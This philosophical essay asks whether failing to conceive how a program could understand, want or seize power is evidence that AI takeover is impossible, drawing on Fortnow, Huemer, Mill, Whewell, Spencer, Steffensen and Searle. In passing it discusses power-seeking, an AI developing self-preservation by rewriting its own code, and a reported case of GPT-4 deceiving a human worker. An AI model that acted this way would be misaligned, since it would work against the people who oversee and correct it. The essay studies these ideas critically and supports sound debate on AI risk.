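# Arguments from inconceivability against AI goals, agency and takeover

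## What an argument from inconceivability claims

An argument from inconceivability concludes that something is impossible because somebody has tried and failed to conceive how it could be so. Philosophers have argued this way about matter, God and the mind for centuries, and some people now argue this way about AI takeover, meaning that AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. They say they cannot see how a computer program could understand anything, want anything or set out to rule, and they take this as a reason to think that no program will.

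In October 2025, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. *Computers Don't Want* (Fortnow, 2025) treats computing as the work of a Turing machine, a device that follows simple instructions, interacts with its input and memory, and produces output. Such a machine "does not have wants or desires". Fortnow argues that an AI system may seem to pursue goals because of its training, and that if nobody can follow what the program is doing, this is due to complexity and isn't evidence of desire. Fortnow accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but doubts that a program can want anything.

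Between "it only follows instructions" and "it wants nothing" a step is missing. A reader put a finger on it in the comments, asking whether human brains do something fundamentally different from computation. Fortnow could fill the gap in more than one way. One way is to say that nobody can conceive how following instructions could ever add up to wanting, and then the argument takes this general form:

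1. I cannot conceive how a program could do X.
2. If I cannot conceive how something could be so, it is impossible, or at least very unlikely.
3. An AI that took over on its own initiative would have to do X.
4. So no AI will take over on its own initiative.

Sceptics put four different things in the place of X: understanding, wanting, wanting to dominate, and having a workable way to take over. The philosopher Michael Huemer addresses all four in one essay, *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*. On understanding, he updates a thought experiment of John Searle's. A person sits in a room with a book of 175 billion numbers, multiplies and adds for a million years, and passes out a slip of paper that happens to encode a chatbot's reply. The person would understand neither the prompt nor the reply, and Huemer sees no reason to think a computer doing the same sums would understand them either.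 On wanting, he holds that the usual extinction stories depend on the AI literally having desires, as people do. Even if it had them, he argues, its designers would probably have given it kind ones, and more intelligent beings don't always try to exterminate less intelligent ones. Humans, for example, have not tried to wipe out all the ants. On takeover, he compares a malevolent AI to a genius in a prison cell with the guard on the outside.

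Huemer uses these as fallback positions, each for a reader who has not accepted the one before. Other sceptics defend one and concede the rest. Fortnow accepts that an AI could have the means to do harm but denies that it would want anything. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. An AI that values something wants at least one thing, so Fortnow and Franzen cannot both be right about why the danger is small. Both, however, worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting for itself.

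Whether a takeover would require any of the four is a separate dispute. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, argues that people conflate consciousness with existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that control over resources could help a system with some other task, whether or not the system hates anyone.

### What "I cannot conceive it" can mean

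People use the words of premise 1 for different experiences. A failure to conceive happens when someone tries to imagine coherently how something could be so and cannot. For example, a conjurer has a spectator sign a playing card, and the card turns up inside an uncut lemon. The spectator cannot work out afterwards how it could have been done, even though the card was in the lemon.

Seeing a contradiction in a description goes beyond failing to imagine it, because the contradiction is a specific reason the description cannot be true. If a host plans to seat thirteen guests on twelve chairs, with one guest to a chair and nobody standing, anyone who can count can explain what is wrong with the plan, and someone else can check the explanation. The host's powers of imagination are irrelevant. The lemon spectator has no such reason to offer and can only report having been stumped.

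Ideal conceivability is what a reasoner with all the relevant concepts and no limits of memory or attention could conceive. Actual people get tired, lose track and lack concepts, so they can conceive of some things that an ideal reasoner could not, and fail to conceive of others that an ideal reasoner could. The reference site Arbital's *Conceivability* uses the example of 91, which someone who has not checked its factors can easily conceive of as prime. An ideal reasoner could not, because 91 is 7 times 13. The lemon is an example of the reverse, since a reasoner who knew every method in conjuring would easily conceive of how the trick was done. A sceptic about machine minds reports a failure to conceive and would like it to count as ideal inconceivability. Premise 2 raises the question of whether it can.

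The word "how" is also ambiguous. Almost anybody can picture a machine that wants to rule, and cinema audiences have easily followed Huemer's examples, HAL 9000 and Skynet. But the sceptic has trouble conceiving how adding and multiplying numbers could amount to wanting, or produce it. Conversely, it is easy enough to conceive of a program that writes perfect text and understands nothing, but that doesn't make a program that does understand inconceivable, because the same person may be able to conceive of both.

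### What kind of impossibility a sceptic needs

"Impossible" also has several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) draws the standard picture as nested ovals. The widest oval holds the logical possibilities, which are everything that logic alone allows. The smallest holds the physical possibilities, which the laws of nature allow as well. Between them are the metaphysical possibilities, which the natures of things permit. Water without hydrogen breaks no law of logic, but arguably nothing without hydrogen would be water. Seating thirteen guests on twelve chairs, one to a chair, is logically impossible, while a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible. Something is practically impossible when the laws of nature allow it but nobody has the means to do it in the time available, such as emptying a lake with a teaspoon by the weekend.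 Improbable events are possible in all these senses, and they sometimes happen.

A sceptic about takeover only needs to show that it is practically impossible. The conclusion is a forecast, and if no AI system will ever have the means to take over, whether takeover is logically possible makes no difference to anyone's safety. But what is practically impossible now can become possible later. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, told a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Because that claim covers only AI as of October 2026, a forecast has to rest on his second claim, that AI develops gradually across many fields and so no superpowered system can suddenly appear and rule.

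Arguments from the nature of programs make a stronger claim. They hold that a program cannot want anything, simply because it is a program, so no amount of progress would change that. Much of their appeal is that a sound one would let everybody skip empirical questions about future technology and its setting. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes that judging how likely takeover is means answering those questions, and that philosophers are often poorly placed to answer them.

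Calling an outcome improbable, however, is too weak to count as an argument from inconceivability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television, as Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. A sceptic who replies that extinction is unlikely has not disagreed with either of them, because an event with a one-in-eight chance is also unlikely. LeCun, who has "zero concerns" about extinction according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), clearly means something stronger. Huemer takes a position in between, that the odds are small but still worth some effort to reduce.

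A little arithmetic shows how sure the sceptic has to be. Write T for a takeover on an AI's own initiative, and X for the event that some program comes to do whatever the sceptic finds inconceivable. Then

P(T) = P(T and X) + P(T and not X) ≤ P(X) + P(T and not X).

Premise 2 is meant to keep P(X) small, and premise 3 to keep the other term small. If a sceptic is 95 per cent sure that no program will ever want anything, and leaves a 5 per cent chance that AI takes over without wanting anything, the argument caps the risk at 10 per cent. That cap will not reassure anyone who found Hubinger alarming. The true risk might be far lower, but the sceptic would need another argument to show it.

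### A test for sorting sceptical arguments

Plenty of people arrive at the conclusion without going through premises 1 and 2 at all. To sort their arguments, ask what each one rests on:

- a failure to conceive: the speaker cannot see how a program could do X, and gives that as the reason;
- a positive conceptual proof: the speaker derives, from what a program is and what X is, that no program can do X;
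- induction from past failures: machines, or predictions about machines, have fallen short before and so will again;
- the absence of a motive: the speaker lets the AI be as capable as you like, and argues that nothing would move it to seek control.

A speaker's tone is a poor guide to which of the four grounds they are relying on. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann 2026), the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan tells an interviewer that the idea of systems coming alive and rising up is "complete and absolute nonsense", but people can say that on any of them. A better test is to remove every sentence about what the speaker can or cannot imagine and see whether a reason remains.

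An article on the news site Mind Matters argues that programs can only follow algorithms, that understanding and creativity are not algorithmic, and that no program will therefore have them. This argument does not depend on what anyone can imagine. It is a proof, so anyone who rejects it has to show which premise is wrong. The weaker premise seems to be that understanding is not algorithmic, because it is very close to the point in dispute. LeCun's claim in Seoul that an AI ruler cannot suddenly emerge does not depend on what anyone can imagine either. His reason was that AI progress is gradual, which is an induction from the record, though not strictly from failures.

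Huemer's essay contains several separate arguments. The first is an induction from a failed forecast. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrongly predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Huemer advises discounting today's predictions of disaster as well. Chess programs did overtake the champions about thirty years after that deadline, so this record supports doubt about dates better than doubt about possibility. The remark about ants concerns motive. Huemer seems closest to a pure failure to conceive when he finds it "very hard to see how" a computer would just happen to do the exact things needed to kill everyone. Without that sentence, the essay still has a counting argument. Only a tiny share of the action sequences open to a machine leads to human extinction, so a malfunction is very unlikely to produce one. That is a real reason for doubt, but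 only if nothing in the machine is steering towards such sequences.

Fortnow's argument is the hard one to classify. It never mentions imagination, so there is no such claim to strike out, but it still lacks a step. If Fortnow means that wanting excludes rule-following by definition, the argument is the outline of a proof, and Fortnow still has to answer the commenter who brought up brains. It is an unstated argument from inconceivability if Fortnow means instead that nobody can see how rules could add up to a want.

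"Why would it want to?" can also express either an argument from inconceivability or a proper argument from motive. If left unanswered, the question expresses only a failure to conceive of a motive. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, suggests an answer. Although people project onto machines drives that machines lack, an unfeeling system that modified its own code to compete for resources could still develop tendencies towards self-preservation. A proper argument from motive gives a reason why the motive would be absent, or why the case for its presence fails. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), for example, sets aside whether anyone can build powerful AI agents and disputes the step from "power would help this agent reach its goals" to "this agent will go after power".

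Sorting these arguments matters because they need different replies. If someone argues that a thing is impossible because they can't conceive of it, one real instance refutes them, since whatever is actual is possible. The same instance may not refute a conceptual proof, because the proof's defender will deny that it is an instance. For example, someone who holds that fluency does not amount to understanding can accept that a chatbot is fluent and still deny that it understands.

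It is hard to say how common the pure form is among prominent sceptics, but there is some evidence. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into chains of premises. Existential risk accounted for 209 conclusions, 87 of them optimistic. When the researchers paired optimists with pessimists, about two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes (40.1 per cent) or forecasts (25.7 per cent). Most of the rest concerned facts or values, and roughly 4 per cent concerned definitions, the category where one would expect to find disputes over what counts as wanting. The optimists' main arguments were that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence (10 chains) and that AI, being designed and not evolved, lacks the drives that would make it dangerous (6 chains). On their face,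 these are a forecast and an argument from motive. Still, across all topics, 76 per cent of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and premise 2 is the sort of thing people leave unstated. Saying that there is no credible path can also mean only that the speaker cannot see one.

Some sceptics object to how AI is discussed or to the evidence offered, without claiming that anything is impossible or inconceivable. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interviewer suggests that Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, thinks the concept of superintelligence absurd. Jordan replies that it is "not absurd" but is a science-fiction term, and harmful once it dominates public debate. Ball objects to the AI industry setting the terms of the discussion. Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), disputes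 the evidence, calling a much-repeated story about GPT-4 deceiving a human worker wildly misleading.

Many well-known sceptics argue from proof, from the record or from motive, so it would be unfair to accuse them of a failure of imagination before checking their arguments. This applies to the philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, whose objections to AI are the most famous, as much as to LeCun and the columnists of 2026. If the accusation is correct, whether the sceptic's argument succeeds depends on premise 2.

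## Whether failing to conceive something is evidence that it is impossible

Premise 2 is the step from "I cannot conceive how this could be so" to "it is impossible, or at least very unlikely". The Victorian philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill argued for years over a version of this step. Whewell thought that, in the right circumstances, being unable to conceive of something being false shows that it must be true. Mill replied in *A System of Logic* that this inability mostly reflects what a person is used to.

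Whewell argued that experience cannot show that something must be true. Even if every cud-chewing animal examined so far has cloven hoofs, the next one might not, and no number of observations gives a reason why it must. Yet nobody expects that three and two will someday make seven. Whewell's explanation was that we cannot conceive the reverse of a necessary truth "even by an effort of imagination", and he inferred that such truths rest on something better than experience.

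Whewell judged impossibility by what people can distinctly conceive, so the mere fact that something stumps somebody does not make it impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* explains that he thought the mind supplies certain basic ideas, such as space, cause and substance, in undeveloped form, and that scientific work makes them clear. Once they are clear, certain truths follow from them, just as 15 follows from the meanings of "seven", "eight" and "addition". A beginner at geometry may see nothing absurd in two straight lines enclosing a space, but on Whewell's view that is because the beginner does not yet have a clear idea of space.

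This comes close to ideal conceivability, with a trained scientist in place of the ideal reasoner. It also let Whewell argue that, although people discovered the first law of motion by experiment, anyone with a clear idea of cause could now see that it had to be true. The law is that a moving body keeps its speed and direction unless a force acts on it. The weak point in his view is the assumption that whatever our clear ideas exclude cannot happen in the world. Whewell defended it by saying that God made the world according to certain ideas and gave human minds the germs of the same ones. Anyone who doesn't accept that answer needs another reason to trust clear ideas as a guide to what is possible.

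### Mill's cases

Mill explained inconceivability psychologically. People who have always met two things together find it increasingly hard to think of them apart, and may eventually be unable to. He concluded that whether someone can conceive of a thing is "very much an affair of accident", and supported this with cases from the history of science.

The simplest example concerns the antipodes, the places on the opposite side of the globe. Highly educated people once refused to believe that anybody could live there, because they could not conceive of gravity acting "upwards". All their lives, they had seen unsupported things fall in one direction.

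Another case is action at a distance. The followers of Descartes rejected Newton's theory that all bodies attract each other because they thought a body cannot act where it is not. They believed instead, without any evidence, that invisible whirlpools of matter carried the planets round. Newton himself found the idea so hard to conceive that he supposed some subtle ether must transmit the force. Mill noticed that the scientists of his day had learned to conceive of the sun attracting the earth across empty space, but still could not conceive of it lighting the earth without a medium. Physicists dropped that medium too, some decades after Mill died.

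The Cartesians deserve a little more credit than he gave them. Their discomfort with Newton's theory had some basis, because in Einstein's theory gravity spreads from place to place rather than acting directly across a distance. But they were wrong about the whirlpools and wrong to think that their discomfort refuted Newton's theory.

Mill's favourite example was Whewell himself. Chemical elements combine in fixed proportions, so that water, for example, always contains about eight grams of oxygen for each gram of hydrogen. Whewell conceded that nobody could have established this without laborious experiments, but then asked how we could conceive of elements combining in any other way. The discoverer of the law was still alive, and within a few decades of learning it Whewell had become unable to imagine the world without it, even though substances such as salt and sand can be mixed in any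 proportion. When challenged, Whewell said he had only meant that chemists of the future might come to see the law as necessary.

According to Mill, experts who have used a theory for a long time come to have a picture of nature full of facts that contradict its rivals, so they fail when they try to fit a rival theory into it. The rival is conceivable in itself, and someone who doesn't know those facts can conceive of it easily. The experts reject it because it conflicts with experience, but they come to believe that it was inconceivable all along.

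The dispute bears on computer scientists such as Fortnow, who knows far better than most people what a program is and says that it has no wants. On Whewell's view, such an expert may have a distinct idea of a program and see that the idea excludes wanting. On Mill's view, the expert may have spent a career among programs that wanted nothing and may no longer be able to conceive of one that wants something. Both philosophers would expect the expert to be confident, so the confidence can't settle which of them is right.

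Mill chose cases where people had wrongly judged something impossible, so his examples prove that people sometimes find real things inconceivable, but not how often. He also believed that even "two and one make three" is a truth learned from experience, which many readers will find hard to accept. But the historical cases do not depend on that theory. Someone who thinks arithmetic is necessary can still agree that the Cartesians mistook a habit of thought for an insight into what is possible.

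### Spencer's defence of the test

Herbert Spencer, in *Essays*, defended the test of inconceivability by explaining how to apply it properly. "The bird was brown" is not a necessary truth, because anybody can imagine the bird as green. "The ice was cold" is harder to test, because hot ice is difficult to imagine. But with some effort a person can imagine water that freezes above blood heat, so the ice was not necessarily cold either. Spencer held that nobody can conceive of motion without something that moves, and that only connections which survive such attempts count as necessary. Someone who gave up at the first difficulty would have wrongly declared hot ice inconceivable. Under enough pressure, water freezes well above blood heat.

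When something people found inconceivable turns out to be true, Spencer blames the people who applied the test of inconceivability. He thinks their mistake shows only a "liability to error" about which connections are unbreakable. In a treatise that Mill quotes at length, Spencer compares the test with logic, arguing that people have drawn bad inferences millions of times and nobody concludes that valid inference is worthless.

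This defence also suggests how the errors come about. Spencer's test is for a single connection between ideas, and an argument has to pass it link by link. People misapply it when they test a complex proposition all at once. "Men are standing on the far side of the globe" involves assumptions about weight, support and the direction "down". If the doubters had tested those assumptions separately, they might have noticed that "down" need not be the same direction everywhere. This explanation works less well for the Cartesians, because "a body cannot act where it is not" is already a very simple proposition.

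Mill denied that length alone makes reasoning less secure. He argued that if every step relies on the same axiom, a hundred steps involve only one chance of error, because the axiom is either true or not. That is correct about the axiom but ignores mistakes in applying it. Someone who gets each step right 99 times in 100, with independent mistakes, has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred steps without one. Spencer had the stronger argument here, but it does not help a sceptic about AI, because "a program wants something" is a very complex proposition, and nobody has tested the connection between the program and wanting step by step. The program may carry out billions of operations, and "wants" covers a great deal of behaviour and perhaps feeling too.

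Spencer also argued that a failure to conceive something sums up our experience. Because we constantly experience facts, he reasoned, what we cannot conceive must conflict with everything we have met so far, and no test could do better than that. He extended this to our ancestors, whose experiences he thought we inherit. Mill asks why we should rely on the summary when we could cite the experience itself and judge how strong it is, which varies a great deal. All the metals anyone had handled sank in water until Humphry Davy isolated potassium, and Europeans knew only white swans until they reached Australia. Failures to conceive also don't always follow experience. The Cartesians saw unsupported bodies fall every day but invented hidden machinery to explain it, because their sense of what was conceivable had overridden what they saw.

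Even if our sense of what is conceivable summarises past experience, little of that experience is relevant to machines. Our distant ancestors never dealt with programs, and most of the programs people have dealt with were simple. A sceptic whose reason is that no program so far has wanted anything can present that record as an inductive argument. Others can then ask whether the new programs resemble the old ones, a question people tend to miss when the sceptic says only "I cannot conceive it".

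Mill distinguishes two meanings of "inconceivable". Sometimes people cannot form the idea at all. When they try to picture the last point of space, for example, they picture more space beyond it. At other times they can form the idea but cannot believe it. People could once picture men standing at the antipodes, with their feet towards ours, but were sure that the men would fall off. People can also believe something they cannot conceive. Educated people believe that the earth turns, yet at dawn hardly any of them can conceive of what they see except as the sun going up.

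Sceptics can picture a machine that wants something, such as HAL 9000, but are sure that a real computer would only do arithmetic. This is more like the old doubt about the antipodes, where people could picture someone standing on the far side of the Earth but were sure they would fall off, than like our inability to picture an end to space. A better concept of "down" resolved the doubt about the antipodes, and a better concept of wanting might do the same for machines. A sceptic can fairly reply that a new concept sometimes just changes the subject. If we stretch "want" until a thermostat wants a warm room, we haven't discovered anything about thermostats. Whether a new concept would correct a mistake about computers or just change the subject depends on what wanting is, and nobody can settle that by reporting what they can imagine.

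### The entailment thesis and the evidential thesis

Recent philosophers have written much more about whether conceiving of something shows that it is possible than about whether failing to conceive of it shows that it is impossible. One paper in Steffensen's doctoral dissertation, *Conceivability and the Epistemology of Modality* (Aarhus University, 2015), addresses the second question. It distinguishes the entailment thesis, that whatever is inconceivable is impossible, from the evidential thesis, that a failure to conceive of something is some evidence that it is impossible.

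The entailment thesis, that whatever is inconceivable is impossible, would give sceptics about AI a conclusive argument if it were true, but it has many counterexamples, and one is enough to refute it. The thesis implies that everything possible is conceivable, and it would be remarkable if human minds could conceive of everything possible. Taken literally, it even implies that when someone fails to conceive of something because they are tired or drugged, that thing is impossible until they recover.

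One reply Steffensen considers on a defender's behalf is to weaken the "if … then" in "if something is inconceivable, then it is impossible", so that it no longer implies that everything possible is conceivable. Logicians have conditionals that behave this way. This doesn't help, because an inconceivable possibility would make the first half true and the second half false, and no useful conditional is true in such a case.

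A better idea is to explain the counterexamples away. The philosopher Dominic Gregory reports that he cannot imagine parallel lines meeting, although parallel lines can meet. Perhaps he was tacitly thinking of Euclidean geometry, in which they can't, and so misdescribed what he had failed to imagine. People may also say they are unable to conceive of something when they are unwilling to. Steffensen's examples are inconvenient truths, such as global warming, and morally repugnant scenarios. He doubts that every counterexample can be explained away like this.

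Even if every counterexample were a case of people wrongly thinking they found something inconceivable, the sceptic would still have a problem. Suppose the Cartesians were mistaken about their own minds and only thought they found action at a distance inconceivable. The entailment thesis then survives, but nobody can be sure any longer that they have found something inconceivable rather than merely seeming to, so the doubt moves from premise 2 to premise 1. Spencer's defence has the same drawback. If the test failed in the past because of the people using it, a sceptic in 2026 has to show that they are better at using it than the Cartesians were.

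Restricting the thesis to an ideal reasoner raises a similar problem. It may well be true that whatever an ideal reasoner could not conceive of is impossible. But sceptics' only evidence is their own failure to conceive of something, so they would have to show that an ideal reasoner would have failed too.

None of these cases refutes the evidential thesis. A failure to conceive of something can be evidence that it is impossible even though people sometimes fail to conceive of possible things, just as a smoke alarm going off is evidence of fire even though burnt toast sometimes sets it off. Steffensen points out that refuting the thesis would take enough inconceivable possibilities to make such failures unreliable. The thesis also doesn't require most possible things to be conceivable. Even if vast numbers of possibilities are beyond anyone's grasp, most of what people actually try and fail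 to conceive of could still be impossible.

One remaining objection is that a failure to conceive is hard to establish. A person shows that something is conceivable by conceiving of it, but if they fail, somebody more able might have succeeded. Steffensen answers with the example of Venus, which the ancients called Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning. Somebody who does not know that these are one planet may think they can conceive of Hesperus without Phosphorus, but they cannot once they learn the fact. A single truth can thus permanently block an apparent conception, and anybody who finds such a truth has positive grounds for saying that the thing is inconceivable. To be certain that something is conceivable, by contrast, they would have to rule out every truth that might block it. This is a good answer when someone can name the blocking truth, but not when they can only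 report that they tried and failed to conceive of the thing.

The other objection is that nothing appears to us when we fail to conceive of something. By contrast, when people conceive of a blue swan, they seem to see that there could be one, and perhaps this gives them some reason to believe it, as seeing a chair gives them reason to believe in the chair. Steffensen is not sure that nothing appears when we fail, since someone who repeatedly tries to conceive of one and one making three may well have a sense of being blocked. More importantly, he argues that evidence does not have to be an appearance, and he describes three other forms it could take.

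### Three ways a failure could count as evidence

The first is knowledge from absence. A detective checks a window for signs of a break-in, finds none and concludes that the burglar came in some other way. This is good reasoning on two assumptions: that a burglar using the window would have left traces, and that the detective would have found them. Glancing at the window from across the street would not do. Steffensen carries the example, which comes from the philosopher Bob Hale, over to inconceivability. Someone who searches thoroughly for a way to conceive of a thing, and finds none, may conclude that it is impossible if two assumptions hold:

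- had it been possible, it would have been conceivable;
- had it been conceivable, this person would have been able to conceive of it.

Even if a program could want something, it is far from obvious that human beings could conceive of how. Hardly anyone can conceive of how cells exchanging chemicals add up to wanting a cup of tea, yet people want tea. Someone who thinks that desires need a soul as well as a brain will reject this counterexample, but most sceptics about AI do not argue from souls. How hard a sceptic has tried also matters. They could try to conceive of a functional desire, an internal state that steers behaviour as a desire would, whether or not anything is felt. They could also study how animals with very simple nervous systems pursue food. A sceptic who has done both and still cannot conceive of a program wanting something has better evidence that it is impossible than one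 who has only pictured a pocket calculator.

Steffensen cites the philosopher Stephen Yablo's distinction between failing to find something conceivable and finding it inconceivable. Someone who can't conceive of a thing may just be unable to tell whether it is conceivable. Many people who think about machine desire are probably in this position, since they can't see how it would work or what would stop it. Being unable to tell supports a claim of impossibility much less than finding machine desire inconceivable would.

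The second form of evidence is the process of trying to imagine something. Suppose someone tries to picture a round square by merging a circle and a square. They notice that each time they give the figure corners, it stops being round, so they can see that the two parts of the description conflict. Steffensen adds a case in which someone takes apart what they have already pictured. A well-known trick drawing seems to show an object with three rods. A viewer who tries to break it down into solid parts finds that the middle rod does not exist, and that no arrangement of real rods would match the picture.

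When people try to imagine a program that only follows instructions and also wants something, they usually seem to picture numbers being multiplied and a desire, with nothing connecting the two. They don't find a contradiction, as they do when they try to imagine a round shape with corners. Breaking the idea into parts gives a mixed result. A program can plainly contain a record of some outcome, a procedure for choosing actions that bring it about, and a tendency to try again when it fails. A sceptic can say that these parts still don't make a want, because a want has to be felt or has to matter to whoever has it. That may be so, but the sceptic is then arguing about what wanting requires and no longer just reporting a failure to conceive of it.

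The second model therefore helps sceptics most when trying to imagine a thing exposes a contradiction, as with the round square, but then they can simply state the contradiction without appealing to inconceivability. If the attempt exposes only a gap, they still don't know how the two ideas connect.

The third form is inference to the best explanation, which treats impossibility as one candidate explanation for the failure to conceive something. Steffensen builds on a procedure of Gregory's. To find out whether Mars could be Venus, you suppose something that is actually true, such as that Mars and Venus are two distinct planets, and then try to imagine Mars being Venus. If you can't, you infer that impossibility best explains the failure. Gregory thought this much less reliable than the matching procedure for possibility, because the limits of human imagination often explain the failure just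 as well.

Steffensen thinks Gregory is too pessimistic, because the procedure allows for something like an experiment. By changing what they suppose, people can find out which supposition makes the difference. If they can imagine a thing under some suppositions and not under others, they have learned where the obstacle lies. He also points out that human imagination may be too permissive as well as too limited, so the inference from imagining something to its being possible needs the same kind of step. (Another philosopher, Murphy, holds that conceivability could be a reliable guide even if inconceivability were not.)

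The experiment is easy to run on machine desire by adding one feature at a time. Most people can still imagine a program wanting something if it runs on silicon, as they do when watching films, and probably also if its designers built it for a purpose. Many sceptics can no longer imagine this once they suppose that every step the program takes follows from a rule. They can test whether rule-following really excludes desire by supposing that every event in a human brain also follows from the laws of physics. Some will then find human desires inconceivable too, and they should doubt the method unless they are willing to give up on human desires. Others will still be able to conceive of human desires but not machine desires, and they need to explain what difference between physical laws and a program's rules accounts for this.

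A sceptic may also fail to conceive of something for reasons other than its impossibility. They may lack a concept, as people once lacked the right concept of "down". The idea may involve more steps than anyone can hold in mind. The sceptic may also be used to thinking about programs in one way, or find the idea unpleasant. The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned against mistaking this kind of failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. These other explanations don't rule out impossibility. The strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier the failure would be if the thing were impossible than if it were possible, and we can put numbers on that.

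### How much one failure is worth

Let I be the claim that X is impossible, and F the event that somebody tries to conceive of X and fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(I given F) = P(F given I) × P(I) ÷ [P(F given I) × P(I) + P(F given not I) × P(not I)].

Suppose that before trying to conceive of X, the person thinks it 50 per cent likely that X is impossible. Suppose too that if X is impossible, they have a 95 per cent chance of failing to conceive of it and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking they have succeeded. How strongly their failure suggests that X is impossible then depends on how often they would fail if X were possible, which we can call the false-alarm rate.

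If the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, one failure to conceive of something raises the probability that it is impossible from 50 per cent to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.025), or 95 per cent. If the rate is 60 per cent, as it may be with unfamiliar mechanisms, an equally vivid failure raises the probability only to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.300), or about 61 per cent.

If somebody tries to conceive of 200 things, half of them impossible, they might fail on 95 of the 100 impossible ones. With the lower false-alarm rate, 5%, they also fail on 5 of the possible ones, so 95 of their 100 failures are on things that are impossible. With the higher rate, 60%, they fail on 60 of the possible ones, so only 95 of their 155 failures are on things that are impossible.

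Other starting points give other results. This table keeps the 95 per cent chance of failing when X is impossible and varies the rest.

| False-alarm rate | Starting from 10 per cent | Starting from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 68 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 35 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 15 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

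In the bottom row, the person fails to conceive of X equally often whether or not X is possible, so the failure is not evidence either way. The left-hand column matters for anyone who starts out thinking that a program that wants things is probably possible. Failing to conceive of one should change that person's view only slightly, even if the same failure raises a sceptic's confidence that it is impossible from 90 to 93 per cent.

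The 95 per cent figure is generous to the sceptic. It suits things whose descriptions contradict themselves, such as round squares. But a sceptic about takeover may need only a practical or physical impossibility, and people often conceive of those. Mill's example is the destruction of matter. He accepted that no natural process destroys matter, but thought that everyone could easily imagine it happening, because a drying puddle or a burning log looks just like it. Inventors have also easily imagined perpetual motion machines. If people fail to conceive of physically impossible things only 50 per cent of the time, and of strange but possible mechanisms 60 per cent of the time, then a failure is very slight evidence that the thing is possible. It would lower the probability of impossibility from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent. These figures are invented, so the result deserves little weight,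 but it shows that failing to conceive of something can be evidence either way.

Asking more people doesn't help much either, because people who share an education, a profession or a stock of examples don't fail independently. If they did, ten failures, each with a false-alarm rate of 60 per cent, would raise the probability that something is impossible from 50 per cent to 99 per cent. A school of Cartesians failed to conceive of action at a distance, but they had all learned the same maxim, so their agreement was little more evidence than one person's failure.

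### What the sceptic has to show

The strength of this evidence depends on the false-alarm rate, which is how often people fail to conceive of things that are possible. Nobody can work out that rate from how strongly something strikes them as inconceivable, because the feeling is the same whether the thing is possible or impossible. A sceptic who relies on the feeling needs some outside reason to believe that, if a program could want something, they would probably have been able to see how.

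A track record on similar questions would be one such reason, but much depends on what counts as similar. People are always right when they fail to conceive of three and two making seven, but their record is more mixed when they fail to conceive of how a mechanism could produce some effect, as in Mill's cases of gravity and light. "How could a program want something?" sounds like a question about a mechanism. A sceptic could insist that it belongs with the arithmetic because the very idea of a program excludes wanting, but they would then have to say what excludes it.

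Essay writing by computer programs is a closer comparison. Probably few people in 2010 could have conceived of how the multiplying and adding in Huemer's room would produce a passable essay, and even people who know the sums still can't follow, number by number, how they do it. Sceptics about machine desire can fairly reply that writing an essay is behaviour, whereas wanting may be more than behaviour. But someone whose sense of what programs could do was wrong about essays should hesitate to trust it about desires, especially if they would have described both failures to conceive in the same words.

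They would also have to show that they seriously tried to conceive of it. They would need the relevant concepts, from the study of brains and animals as well as from programming, and they would have to try several accounts of wanting. They would have to divide the proposition into parts small enough to test, as Spencer required, and be able to say which part they failed to conceive. They would then have to check that they don't fail at the same part when the subject is a human being, whose desires are not in doubt.

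Few people could pass all of this, and a sceptic who does will probably have found a contradiction and can argue from that instead.

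## Searle's argument that a program cannot understand

The philosopher John Searle thought he could prove that running a program is never enough to make anything understand. He illustrated the proof with a story about himself in a room, and philosophers have argued since 1980 over whether the proof would convince anyone without the story.

Gottfried Leibniz told a similar story in 1714. He asked his readers to suppose that a machine could think and feel, and to imagine it enlarged until they could walk into it like a mill. Inside they would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a visitor to an enlarged brain would not find an explanation either, seeing at most squirts of chemicals between cells. Leibniz could accept that because he concluded that no physical thing perceives,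 but few sceptics about AI would say that brains don't perceive.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so, because it held a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story, and that it explains how people understand stories too. Searle called this view strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

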